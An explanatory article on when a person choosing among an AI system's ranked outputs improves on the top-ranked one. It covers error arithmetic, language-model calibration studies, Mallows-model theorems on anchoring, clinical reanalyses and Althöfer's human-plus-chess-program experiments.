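# Human choice among a model's ranked outputs: when it corrects the model's ranking and when it makes things worse

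## Choosing from a model's ranked outputs: terms and arithmetic

Many AI systems produce several possible outputs, rank them, and let a person choose. A face-recognition search returns a page of similar faces, and an examiner decides which, if any, shows the person being sought. Diagnostic software lists the diseases that best fit a patient's symptoms. An image generator draws four pictures and its user keeps one. In each case, the system could simply use its top-ranked output. Having a person choose takes time, and it is worthwhile only if the person's picks are better, on the whole, than the top-ranked outputs they replace.

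The most familiar case is the row of suggested words on a phone. Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses a small language model (a program that estimates which word comes next) with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and shows the three most likely. In an example from *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), the suggestions after "I love you" are "and", "too" and "so much". Gboard puts the top suggestion in the centre, where users are most likely to look, and the other two on either side. The user can tap one or ignore all three.

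The *score* is the number a system gives each candidate in order to rank it. Gboard's score is a probability, but many scores are not. *Confidence* is a score that people read as the chance that an output is right. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of outputs that are right, so 70% of the outputs given 70% confidence should be right. The *top choice* is the candidate the model ranks first, which would be used if nobody chose. The *shortlist* is the k candidates that the person sees, and *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the right candidate, or the best one for outputs such as pictures that have no single right answer. Some systems show a *prediction set*, a shortlist whose length varies with the model's uncertainty and which its designers tune to reach a stated coverage. Gboard's shortlist always has three places. On logged text from American users,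 its top choice matched the next word 16.4% of the time, and its coverage was 27.0%.

When a person picks from the model's shortlist, a *corrected error* is a case where the model's top choice was wrong and the person picked the right candidate. An *introduced error* is a case where the top choice was right and the person picked another candidate. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, call these "good events" and "bad events", and work out when the good outweigh the bad for a person and an algorithm that each have a noisy ranking of the same items. *Complementarity* means that the person and model together do better than either alone. This is harder than beating the model alone, because a skilled person using the list may beat the model's top choice but do worse than they would have without the list. *Anchoring* is the tendency of a person's judgement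 to shift towards the model's order or first suggestion.

### Why the top score can go to the wrong output

The score often measures something other than quality. A language model's most basic score is likelihood, which is how probable a piece of text is given the patterns in the training data. Researchers found on older systems that the likeliest text is often bad. Stahlberg and Byrne showed in 2019, as *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) recounts, that a translation model's most probable output was often an empty string. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that sequence will almost never occur. Human writing is likewise less probable, word for word, than the text found by searching for likely continuations, and *The Curious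 Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) conjectures that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. For open-ended writing, quality rises with likelihood up to a point and then falls, according to work cited in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022).

Those models are obsolete, but the problem persists in newer ones. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured how likelihood relates to correctness in open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. Across different questions, answers with high likelihood were usually more often right. Among 32 answers to the same prompt, however, the likelier ones were on average no more often correct. The correlations scattered evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. This makes likelihood less useful for choosing from a shortlist,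 which consists of rival answers to one prompt. Frontier models are far larger and may do better. In the models tested, likelihood tended to track correctness best on prompts they mostly got right anyway, where a chooser needs the score least.

Many systems rank with a separate *reward model* instead, which engineers train on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. In the common Bradley–Terry version, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, each answer gets a score *r*, and only differences between scores have a meaning:

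P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Raters can prefer a wrong answer, and the formula does not convert a single answer's score into a probability that the answer is correct.

A score can also leave out facts that the person has. Donahue and colleagues use the example of a doctor choosing among labels for a medical record, where the algorithm draws on large amounts of data and the doctor draws on conversations with the patient. A score may also not reflect what this particular person wants. The writer of a message already knows whether they mean "I love you too" or "I love you so much", which no improvement to Gboard's language model will show.

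Miscalibration can leave the ranking unchanged, as when a model inflates every confidence by the same rule. But it makes it harder for a person to judge when to look further, because an inflated "95%" beside the first item can lead them to stop reading.

### How far to trust a language model's confidence

A model's confidence scores can be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, the scores would sort the answers perfectly even though they would be useless as probabilities. Researchers measure sorting with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

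Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of success, and then had it try to solve them. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's mean confidence was 61.7%, but it solved nine of them (10.3%).

| Confidence | Problems | Share solved |
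|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

In every band, the model's confidence was far higher than the share of problems it solved, but that share rose with confidence until the last band, which holds a single problem. The AUROC was 0.71, an estimate based on only nine successes. Even so, a mathematician short of time would have gained by using the model's confidence, because the model solved four of the 17 problems with confidence of 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70.

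Models are usually overconfident, though by how much depends on the task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found that average confidence was 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of one test, estimating a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34.2% when the true chance of being correct was 9.6%. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, were also overconfident when judging whether text contained made-up facts, with mean confidence exceeding accuracy by 18 and 16 percentage points, respectively.

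Models differ a good deal in their Brier scores, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer at 0.105. The paper highlights the finding that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak, because those two models tie to three decimals and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. There is stronger evidence for its other finding, that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, at 0.367.

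*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) counted 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence across models from six laboratories, and 72% of them had a confidence of 80 or more. Under a second, provisional scoring that counted fewer answers as wrong, about half of the wrong answers had confidence that high. Either share is high enough to matter to someone deciding whether to read past the first item.

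On some tasks, a model's confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices and found a mean confidence of 98.8% on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.47. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found AUROCs near 0.50 for GPT-5-mini on tests of spotting deception. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age and found that for five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. That paper cites work by Xie and colleagues that links overconfidence to a likely cause, training methods that optimise a reward.

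Readers should expect such a number to be too high on hard questions, and to separate right answers from wrong ones moderately well on some tasks and not at all on others. They can't tell from the number which kind of task they have. Nearly all these studies compare answers to different questions. Zenn and Geiping's evidence suggests that, at least for likelihood, this is easier than ordering the answers within one list.

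### Corrected errors against introduced errors

Let *p* be the accuracy of the top choice and *C* the coverage of the shortlist. Let *h* be the chance that the person keeps a right top choice, and *r* the chance that the person finds the right candidate when it stands lower on the list. In a share *p* of cases the top choice is right, and the final pick is right with chance *h*. In a share *C* − *p* the right candidate is on the list but not first, and the final pick is right with chance *r*. In the remaining 1 − *C* the right candidate is missing and no pick can succeed. Adding these up:

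accuracy after choice = p·h + (C − p)·r

Without the person, accuracy is *p*. Choice therefore helps only if

(C − p)·r > p·(1 − h)

with corrected errors on the left and introduced errors on the right.

Take 1,000 cases with *p* = 0.70, *C* = 0.88 and *r* = 0.60. The top choice is right in 700, the right candidate stands lower on the list in 180, and in 120 it is absent. The person rescues 60% of the 180, which makes 108 corrected errors. If the person keeps a right top choice 95% of the time, 35 introduced errors come off and accuracy is 77.3%, a clear gain. If the person keeps it only 80% of the time, there are 140 introduced errors and accuracy drops to 66.8%, worse than having nobody choose. The break-even value is

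h = 1 − (C − p)·r / p

which here is 0.846, or roughly 0.85. Someone who rejects a right top choice one time in five sounds tolerably careful, and does harm.

The bar rises as the model improves. In the example the shortlist catches 60% of the top choice's misses (0.18 out of 0.30). Keep that proportion, keep *r* at 0.60, and let *p* grow:

| Top-choice accuracy p | Coverage C | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|
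| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When a model is more accurate, the person choosing from its outputs has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to replace with wrong ones. The same person, with *h* = 0.90, raises accuracy from 70% to 73.8% with one model but lowers it from 90% to 84.6% with a better one.

Scepticism moves *h* and *r* together. A person who leaves the first item more often will find more of the right candidates below it but also reject more of the right ones at the top. In the 1,000 cases, the top choice is right in 700 and wrong but rescuable in 180. Even a person who always picks the right candidate after leaving a rescuable wrong one must be about 3.9 times as likely to leave the top choice in those 180 cases as in the 700 to break even. Simply being more or less sceptical cannot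 produce that difference, so the person needs some information about the particular case that is correlated with the model's error.

A typist knows the intended word, so one who looks at the suggestions will keep it when it is in the centre and spot it when it is at the side. Both *h* and *r* are then near 1, and accuracy rises from 16.4% almost to the ceiling of 27.0%. A person confined to the list can never be more accurate than its coverage. Lengthening the list raises that ceiling, but a longer list takes more reading and contains more wrong candidates to choose by mistake, so *h* and *r* may drop. The formula also treats every error as equally serious, which is reasonable for keyboards but often wrong in medicine.

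### Misreading a ranking

A model's top-ranked output is the one it scores highest, but when there are many possibilities, even that output can be unlikely to be right. The word Gboard suggests in the centre is the model's best single guess, and it is wrong about five times in six.

The gap in quality between adjacent ranks can be small or large. Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.9. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a rater would prefer the first to the second only 52% of the time, but the second to the third 95% of the time. An interface that shows only the ranks 1, 2 and 3 hides this difference.

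People also compare scores across lists, trusting a top score of 8 on one question more than a top score of 5 on another. Pairwise training doesn't justify this, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves that prompt's ranking unchanged but changes every comparison with other prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*. To test how much these constants matter, they selected the top-scoring 30% of a pool of answers to many prompts, then subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and selected again. No ranking within a prompt changed, but between 23% and 50% of the selected answers did, and their mean helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for all six reward models in the main test. The fall shows that the raw scores did carry some information across prompts. But comparability needs a separate test. In the same paper's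 training experiments, the variant that ranked best within prompts selected a worse pool than one also trained to match each prompt's average rating.

Finally, the list may not contain the right answer. Gboard's three suggested words omit the intended one 73% of the time, but this does little harm because the typist notices and keeps typing. A person who does not know the answer beforehand cannot easily notice that it is missing. Five plausible diagnoses look much the same whether or not the patient's disease is among them, and people naturally pick the best option listed. A "none of these" button lets a person recover some of the 1 − *C* cases where the right answer is missing, if they can find it unaided, but it also gives them another way to reject a top choice that was right.

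## A mathematical model of choosing from a shortlist

The inputs to the accuracy formula are how often a person keeps a correct top choice and how often they find the right answer lower down. Predicting those two rates requires assumptions about how the algorithm and the person each make errors, and whether their errors are correlated. Donahue and colleagues make about the simplest assumptions that still give an interesting answer.

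In their model, the goal is to pick the best of n items, and picking the second best has no value. The algorithm ranks all n items imperfectly and shows the person its top k. The person, who also ranks items imperfectly, can choose only from these k and picks the one they rank highest. When k = 1, the algorithm alone determines the choice, and when k = n, the person does.

The imperfect rankings come from the *Mallows model*, a probability distribution over orderings that dates from 1957. It depends on a ranking's *inversions*, the pairs of items that stand in the wrong order relative to each other. If item 1 is the best and item 3 the worst, the ranking 3, 1, 2 has two inversions, because item 3 stands ahead of both the others. The probability of a ranking is

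P(ranking) = e^(−φ × inversions) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and φ is the accuracy parameter. Each extra inversion divides the probability by e^φ, which is about 2.7 when φ = 1. At φ = 0 every order is equally likely, and at high φ the correct order nearly always comes up.

### Three items and a shortlist of two

Let n = 3 and k = 2, and let both parties have φ = 1. There are six possible orders:

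| Order | Inversions | Probability | Shortlist, if the algorithm has this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 48.6% | 1 and 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 17.9% | 1 and 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 17.9% | 1 and 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 6.6% | 2 and 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 6.6% | 1 and 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.4% | 2 and 3 |

Item 1 comes first in the top two rows, so either party alone finds it 66.5% of the time.

Now let them work together, with independent rankings. The algorithm shortlists items 1 and 2 with probability 66.5%, and the person ranks 1 above 2 with probability 73.1% (the sum of the three rows in which 1 precedes 2). It shortlists 1 and 3 with probability 24.5%, and the person ranks 1 above 3 with probability 84.4%. In the remaining 9.0% of cases item 1 is missing from the list. So the chance of ending up with the best item is

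0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 0.693

That is 2.8 percentage points better than the person or the model alone. The gain is small because the person corrects the model's error in 18.64% of all cases but introduces an error in 15.87%. Counting only the introduced errors would make it seem that the person makes the results worse.

When the person and the model are equally accurate, no other way of combining their rankings does better than showing the person two items and letting them choose. Suppose a third party saw both full rankings, knew that both had φ = 1, and knew nothing else about the items. Working through the same six orders shows that their best possible pick would also be right 69.3% of the time.

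### Where the gain comes from

Donahue and colleagues' proof pairs each corrected error with an introduced one. In a corrected error, the algorithm puts a wrong item first and the person picks the best item. If these two items are exchanged in both rankings, the algorithm puts the best item first and the person picks the wrong one, which is an introduced error. Exchanging them again restores the original case, so there are exactly as many corrected errors as introduced ones for any list shorter than n. If all rankings were equally likely, the person's choices would on average not change how often the best item is chosen. Whether they help depends on which case in each pair is more probable.

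With a shortlist of two, the best item must be second in the algorithm's ranking before the exchange. The exchange swaps it with the item above, which removes exactly one inversion and makes the introduced error more likely by a factor of e^φ. In the person's ranking, the best item moves down past a worse one, which adds at least one inversion and makes the introduced error less likely by at least the same factor. When both parties have the same φ, the decrease is therefore at least as large as the increase, so the introduced error is no more likely than the corrected one. This gives Theorem 1, which states that with equal accuracy, independent rankings and a shortlist of two, the pair always does better than either party alone.

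In the three-item example there are six such pairs, and five of them tie exactly. The whole 2.77-point gain comes from the sixth, so the person helps only when the shortlist contains the best item and a clearly bad one. In the sixth pair's corrected error, the algorithm ranks the items 3, 1, 2 and the person ranks them 1, 2, 3, which happens 3.20% of the time. In its introduced error, the algorithm ranks them 1, 3, 2 and the person ranks them 3, 2, 1, which happens 0.43% of the time.

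That suggests the list can be improved by filling it with worse alternatives. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver who picks her best route 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. If a map application shows her only the best and third-best routes, she always picks the best one. They prove that when only the best item has any value, the most helpful algorithm is one whose rankings vary around an order that puts the best item first and the others from worst to second best.

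In the three-item example, if the algorithm's rankings scatter around 1, 3, 2 instead of 1, 2, 3, it still finds item 1 on its own 66.5% of the time, but joint accuracy rises from 69.3% to 74.0%. Errors about the best item lower joint accuracy. Song and colleagues show that the worst algorithm scatters around an order with the best item last and the rest in the correct order. In this example, joint accuracy then falls to 25.5%.

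This result depends on the second-best item being worth nothing, so it doesn't justify padding shortlists with poor items. In Song and colleagues' simulations with four items, the correctly ordered algorithm did best when the items differed moderately in value, and the reversed one did better only when the top item was worth far more than the rest.

The milder, practical lesson is that near-duplicates of the best answer make a list harder to use. Song and colleagues also extend Theorem 1 to longer lists. If the algorithm and the person are equally accurate and agree on every item the person values, the person does better with any list longer than one item and shorter than the full set than they would alone.

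When many people with different tastes share one algorithm, it can leave some of them worse off than if they had chosen unaided. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the list that maximises total satisfaction serves the 99% and harms the 1%. Song and colleagues simulated a restaurant menu offering three of five kinds of sushi, using about 5,000 real preference rankings and adding artificial noise to the diners' choices. Once the diners' choices reached a certain level of accuracy, a fixed menu helped fewer of them as their accuracy rose further.

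### Anchoring and the length of the list

So far the person has ignored the order in which the algorithm lists its items. Donahue and colleagues model anchoring to that order with a weight w between 0 and 1. The person's ranking becomes less probable with each pair of items it inverts relative to the correct order or the algorithm's order. Inversions relative to the correct order have weight 1 − w, and those relative to the algorithm's order have weight w.

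At w = 1 the person's ranking scatters around the algorithm's. In the three-item example they then prefer the first item on the list to the second 73.1% of the time, whether or not it is the better one. They keep a right top choice at that rate and rescue a wrong one only 26.9% of the time, so joint accuracy is

0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 = 0.552

Theorem 2 generalises this loss by showing that, with full anchoring, the person and algorithm together always do worse than the algorithm alone, whatever their accuracies, for any list of at least two but fewer than n items. The proof uses the same exchange of items, which still removes inversions from the algorithm's ranking. But the person now measures everything against that ranking, so for them the exchange only swaps two labels and leaves the probability unchanged. In each pair of cases matched by the exchange, the one in which the person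 introduces an error is therefore more likely.

The theorem is less damning than it sounds, because a fully anchored person in this model has no knowledge of their own. They copy the algorithm's order with random errors, which can only do harm. Someone who always accepted the top choice would match the algorithm exactly.

Partial anchoring is more realistic. The model's formulas give these accuracies for three items at φ = 1:

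| Anchoring weight w | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 66.5% |
| 0.25 | 66.5% | 66.1% | 62.9% |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 55.2% | 51.1% |

The benefit of a shortlist of two disappears once w reaches about 0.22. Anchoring hurts longer lists more, because the extra cases they cover are those in which the algorithm ranked the best item low, and an anchored person tends to pass over low-ranked items. Donahue and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five items, where the person and algorithm together did better than either alone only if anchoring was weak or the list was short. They got similar results when they replaced the Mallows model with one in which each party ranks the items by their values plus random noise.

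Donahue and colleagues suggest that the anchored case can also stand for an algorithm and a person who rely on the same information and so make the same mistakes. Shared information does damage of its own when people fail to notice it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who estimates a quantity and treats the AI's estimate as independent confirmation of their own. Their expected squared error is

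1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where τ_A is the precision of the AI's information, T is the total precision of the AI's information, the person's and what both knew beforehand, and λ measures the overlap. If each of the three precisions is 1, either party alone has an error of 0.5. The person with AI help does better than that only while λ is below 0.75. Above it, double-counting costs more than the extra information is worth.

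Overlap may be less of a problem between people and machines than among people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites evidence that people's decisions correlate more with other people's than with a machine's.

### When one party is more accurate

Suppose one party has φ = 1 and finds the best of three items 66.5% of the time, while the other has φ = 1.2 and finds it 71.8% of the time. If the person is the more accurate one, the pair finds the best item 72.8% of the time, about one point more than the person alone. If the algorithm is the more accurate one, the pair finds it only 70.8% of the time, so the algorithm would do better alone.

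The reason is that the two parties do different jobs. A more accurate algorithm puts the best item on the shortlist more often, but it was usually there already. A more accurate person makes a better final pick in every case where the item is on the list. (Lemma 4 of the preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round. Its own proof concludes that the more accurate party should choose last, and the figures above, which come from the paper's formula, agree.)

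The formula also shows how different the two parties can be before the benefit disappears. Again with three items and a shortlist of two:

| Person's accuracy alone | The pair beats both parties if the algorithm's accuracy alone is between |
|---|---|
| 66.5% | 58.7% and 70.4% |
| 86.7% | 80.7% and 87.9% |
| 95.0% | 92.3% and 95.2% |

An algorithm that is moderately weaker than a person can still help that person. But a highly accurate person can add almost nothing to an algorithm that is even slightly better than they are. In an apparent counterexample from chess, an amateur gained by choosing between moves suggested by stronger programs.

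The loss with a better algorithm is avoidable because it comes from the person ignoring the algorithm's order. Suppose the algorithm has φ = 1.2, the person has φ = 1, and the person keeps the algorithm's top choice unless their own ranking puts its runner-up first and its top choice last. The pair then reaches 73.2%, compared with 71.8% for the algorithm alone. Following the order this far is sensible, and it differs from anchoring because the person forms their own ranking first and overrides the algorithm only when they strongly disagree.

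Clinical data fit the asymmetry, though they concern yes-or-no diagnoses and not shortlists. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Counting corrected and introduced errors from their data gives:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Corrected errors | Introduced errors |
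|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

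In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the final decisions were worse than the AI's. In the three where the clinicians were more accurate, the final decisions were better than both the AI's and the clinicians'. This evidence is limited to seven studies, five of which used a simulated AI.

Campagner and colleagues prove that, if the final decision always follows the clinician and the AI when they agree, complementarity occurs exactly when two conditions hold. Decisions that side with the clinician against the AI must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions that side with the AI against the clinician. These conditions restate the requirement that corrected errors outnumber introduced ones and add the same requirement for the clinician's own errors, so they are more an accounting rule than a prediction, though a hospital can use them to decide what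 to count.

Their explanation of the four failures is less convincing. They describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but their own counts show that clinicians deferred too little. In those four studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time, but clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right also kept theirs in 59% to 84% of cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a mathematical model of advice-taking, in which freely accepting advice from a more accurate AI can help even people who are poor at telling good advice from bad.

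### Knowing something the ranking misses

The Mallows model represents a person's knowledge with a single number, φ, but real choosers often know a specific fact about each candidate that the ranking leaves out. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) models a hiring manager who has a noisy ranking and also knows which candidates already have jobs. Being employed ("busy") suggests quality but makes a candidate less likely to accept an offer.

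Suppose there is one star and the other candidates are worth nothing to the firm. The star is free with probability 10% and each of the others with probability 40%, so the odds of being free are six times as high for an ordinary candidate. Suppose also that a busy candidate is worth half as much as a free one, because they may decline. The best strategy depends on six divided by two, which is three. Because this number is above 1, the manager should prefer busy candidates. If the top candidate is free, she should skip to the first busy one below, provided the star is at most three times as likely to be ranked first as to be ranked in that lower place. If busy candidates were worth only a twelfth as much as free ones, the number would be one half, and she should prefer free candidates. If the top candidate were busy, she should then skip to the first free one below, provided the star is at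 least half as likely to be ranked there as to be ranked first.

As the ranking becomes more accurate, the star is more likely to be near the top, so the manager should search less far down the list. The clinicians' overriding lacked this discipline. Her results also improve, but she may pick the top candidate less often. This can happen if she prefers candidates who are free, because a better ranking puts the star first more often, and she passes over the star, who is usually busy. A company that judges its ranking by how often users take the first item could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure.

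Whether people have such knowledge in a given job is something one can test. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's won't settle it, since a person can know something valuable and still make worse decisions overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that works as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases that look identical to the algorithm, with the same value for every input.
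2. Within each pair, swap the two expert decisions with probability one half, and count the errors that result across all pairs.
3. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the experts use only the algorithm's inputs, swapping their decisions within a pair should not change the number of errors on average. If swapping reliably adds errors, the experts are using information that the inputs don't contain.

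Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had admitted or sent home. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk with nine inputs. About 42% of the patients turned out to need admission, but doctors admitted 86%, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

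Despite those figures, there is a reason to keep the doctors, who used information that the score lacks. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). That information may have included whether a patient takes blood thinners, which worsen bleeding and which the score ignores.

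Swapping changed nothing in the other 956 pairs, mostly because doctors admitted nearly everyone. The test is therefore strong evidence that the doctors' extra knowledge exists, but much weaker evidence that it changes many decisions. The test also doesn't rule out a better algorithm, since one that read the patient's medication list might capture part of what the doctors knew. The same method could be used to audit people who choose from a shortlist, by pairing cases in which the algorithm gave the same scores. Alur and colleagues note that a model's prediction can take the place of the raw inputs. In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah use human judgement to separate cases that look the same to an algorithm.

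The test becomes harder to interpret when the expert's decision affects the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of it to college advisers at Georgia State University, who had software that flagged students at risk. Five kinds of advice, making up about two thirds of the advisers' interventions, passed the test. Advisers' notes mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances that were not available to the software. But if students who received a certain kind of advice did better than similar students who didn't, the advisers may have known whom to give it to, or the advice may help anyone who gets it. The paper proves that observational data alone cannot show that the advisers targeted their help expertly.

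## Chess: an amateur choosing between two programs' moves

Between 1985 and 1997, Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and club chess player, chose between moves proposed by two different chess programs. He called the combination 3-Hirn, German for "triple brain". The programs soon became much stronger than he was, but the combination still seems to have played better than the programs alone. In the mathematical model, by contrast, a person who is clearly less accurate than the algorithm makes its results worse by choosing from its list.

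Althöfer (1985), in *The "Dreihirn"*, traces the idea of having an amateur choose between two programs' moves to a weakness of the programs of the time, which played aimlessly when nothing immediate was happening on the board. In 1984 the Scottish master David Levy had beaten the computer world champion, Cray Blitz, by keeping positions closed and waiting while it damaged its own position with pointless moves. Althöfer took his remedy from architecture, where someone who wants a football stadium invites several designs and a jury picks one.

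For every move, the human runs both programs on the position. If they propose the same move, he must play it. If they differ, he must play one of the two. The programs handle tactics, the short forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, and should prevent any blunder that an opponent could punish at once. The human supplies a long-term plan by picking whichever proposal fits it. Althöfer's *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* reports that the programs agreed on about 60% of moves, which left the human a choice on the rest.

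### A game from 1985

In the first trial, Althöfer used two modest chess computers, Mephisto II and Mephisto III, against eight club players from his region. Whenever he had a choice, he took the sharper move. He and the computers won 7 of the 20 games and lost 13.

Althöfer published the last game, a loss to Axel Boldt, with both machines' proposals at every turn. They disagreed on 21 of the 33 moves. Four of those disagreements show what the arrangement could and could not do:

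| Move | Mephisto II | Mephisto III | Played | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Knight takes pawn on c6 | Knight to a4 | Knight takes pawn | Wins a pawn |
| 14 | Knight to a4 | Knight takes pawn on b4 | Knight takes pawn | Takes another pawn |
| 25 | Queen takes pawn on h6 | Knight to f6, with check | Queen takes pawn | Misses a rook move that wins at once |
| 28 | Knight to c4 | Queen to h4 | Knight to c4 | Loses to a queen sacrifice |

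On moves 13 and 14 the choice worked as intended. Each machine found one capture and missed the other, and Althöfer took both. At move 28 he picked the wrong candidate. The other, a queen move, would have left the position unclear. Instead, Boldt gave up his queen for the knight on c4, threatening mate, and White resigned five moves later. At move 25 neither machine proposed the winning rook move, so the rules barred Althöfer from playing it.

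The blunder at move 28 was tactical, the kind of error the programs were supposed to screen out, but they could not search far enough ahead to catch it. A human who relies on that screening to concentrate on plans is exposed to any blunder the programs miss.

### The ratings

An Elo rating is calculated from a player's results and scaled so that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, counting a draw as half a point. A performance rating is the rating at which a particular set of results would be exactly as expected. Whittington, in *AEGON NEWS*, lists the team's performances over a decade in which Althöfer's own rating stayed at about 1900–1950. The last column is the team's performance rating minus the stronger program's rating.

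| Year | Programs' ratings | Opponents | Games | Team's performance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500, 1500 | Club players | 20 | 1720 | 220 |
| 1987 | 1800, 1800 | Strong club players | 20 | 2100 | 300 |
| 1989 | 1960, 2090 | An international master | 8 | 2250 | 160 |
| 1992 | 2230, 2260 | Masters and computers | 25 | 2500 | 240 |
| 1993 | 2250, 2260 | Humans at the AEGON tournament | 6 | 2400 | 140 |
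| 1994 | 2230, 2260 | Clodra tournament | 6 | 2550 | 290 |
| 1995 | 2450, 2390 | Grandmaster Christopher Lutz | 8 | 2525 | 75 |

The team could show a gain in this table and still lose overall. In 1985 it scored seven points from 20 games (35%) with a performance rating of 1720, which by the Elo formula implies opponents rated about 1830. A program rated 1500 would be expected to score two or three points against them, so seven was an improvement. But Althöfer would have been expected to score 12 or 13 without any computer, so he would have done better playing alone.

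Complementarity first appears in 1987, when the team performed better than both the programs and Althöfer. The programs were about 300 rating points stronger than Althöfer by 1992 and about 500 by 1995, but the team still performed better than they did. It nevertheless lost to Lutz, 4.5 to 3.5.

### Longer lists and real alternatives

Althöfer also tried the simplest shortlist, a single program's best two moves. He called this variant "Double-Fritz with Boss", after the program Fritz, and it beat grandmaster Gennady Timoshchenko 4.5–3.5 in 1996. The human almost always has a choice, since a program's first and second moves always differ, but Althöfer reports that the two are often much alike. Asking for two moves also slows the program down, so it may miss a better third one.

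In List-3-Hirn, two programs each list several moves, usually three, and the human picks one from either list. In 1997 List-3-Hirn beat Artur Yusupov, then Germany's top player, 5–3. They played shuffle chess, which scrambles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. This suited Althöfer, the amateur choosing the moves, who concedes in *Multi-Fritz with Boss versus IM R. Vasquez* (1999) that top-level play in normal chess is impossible without hard preparation.

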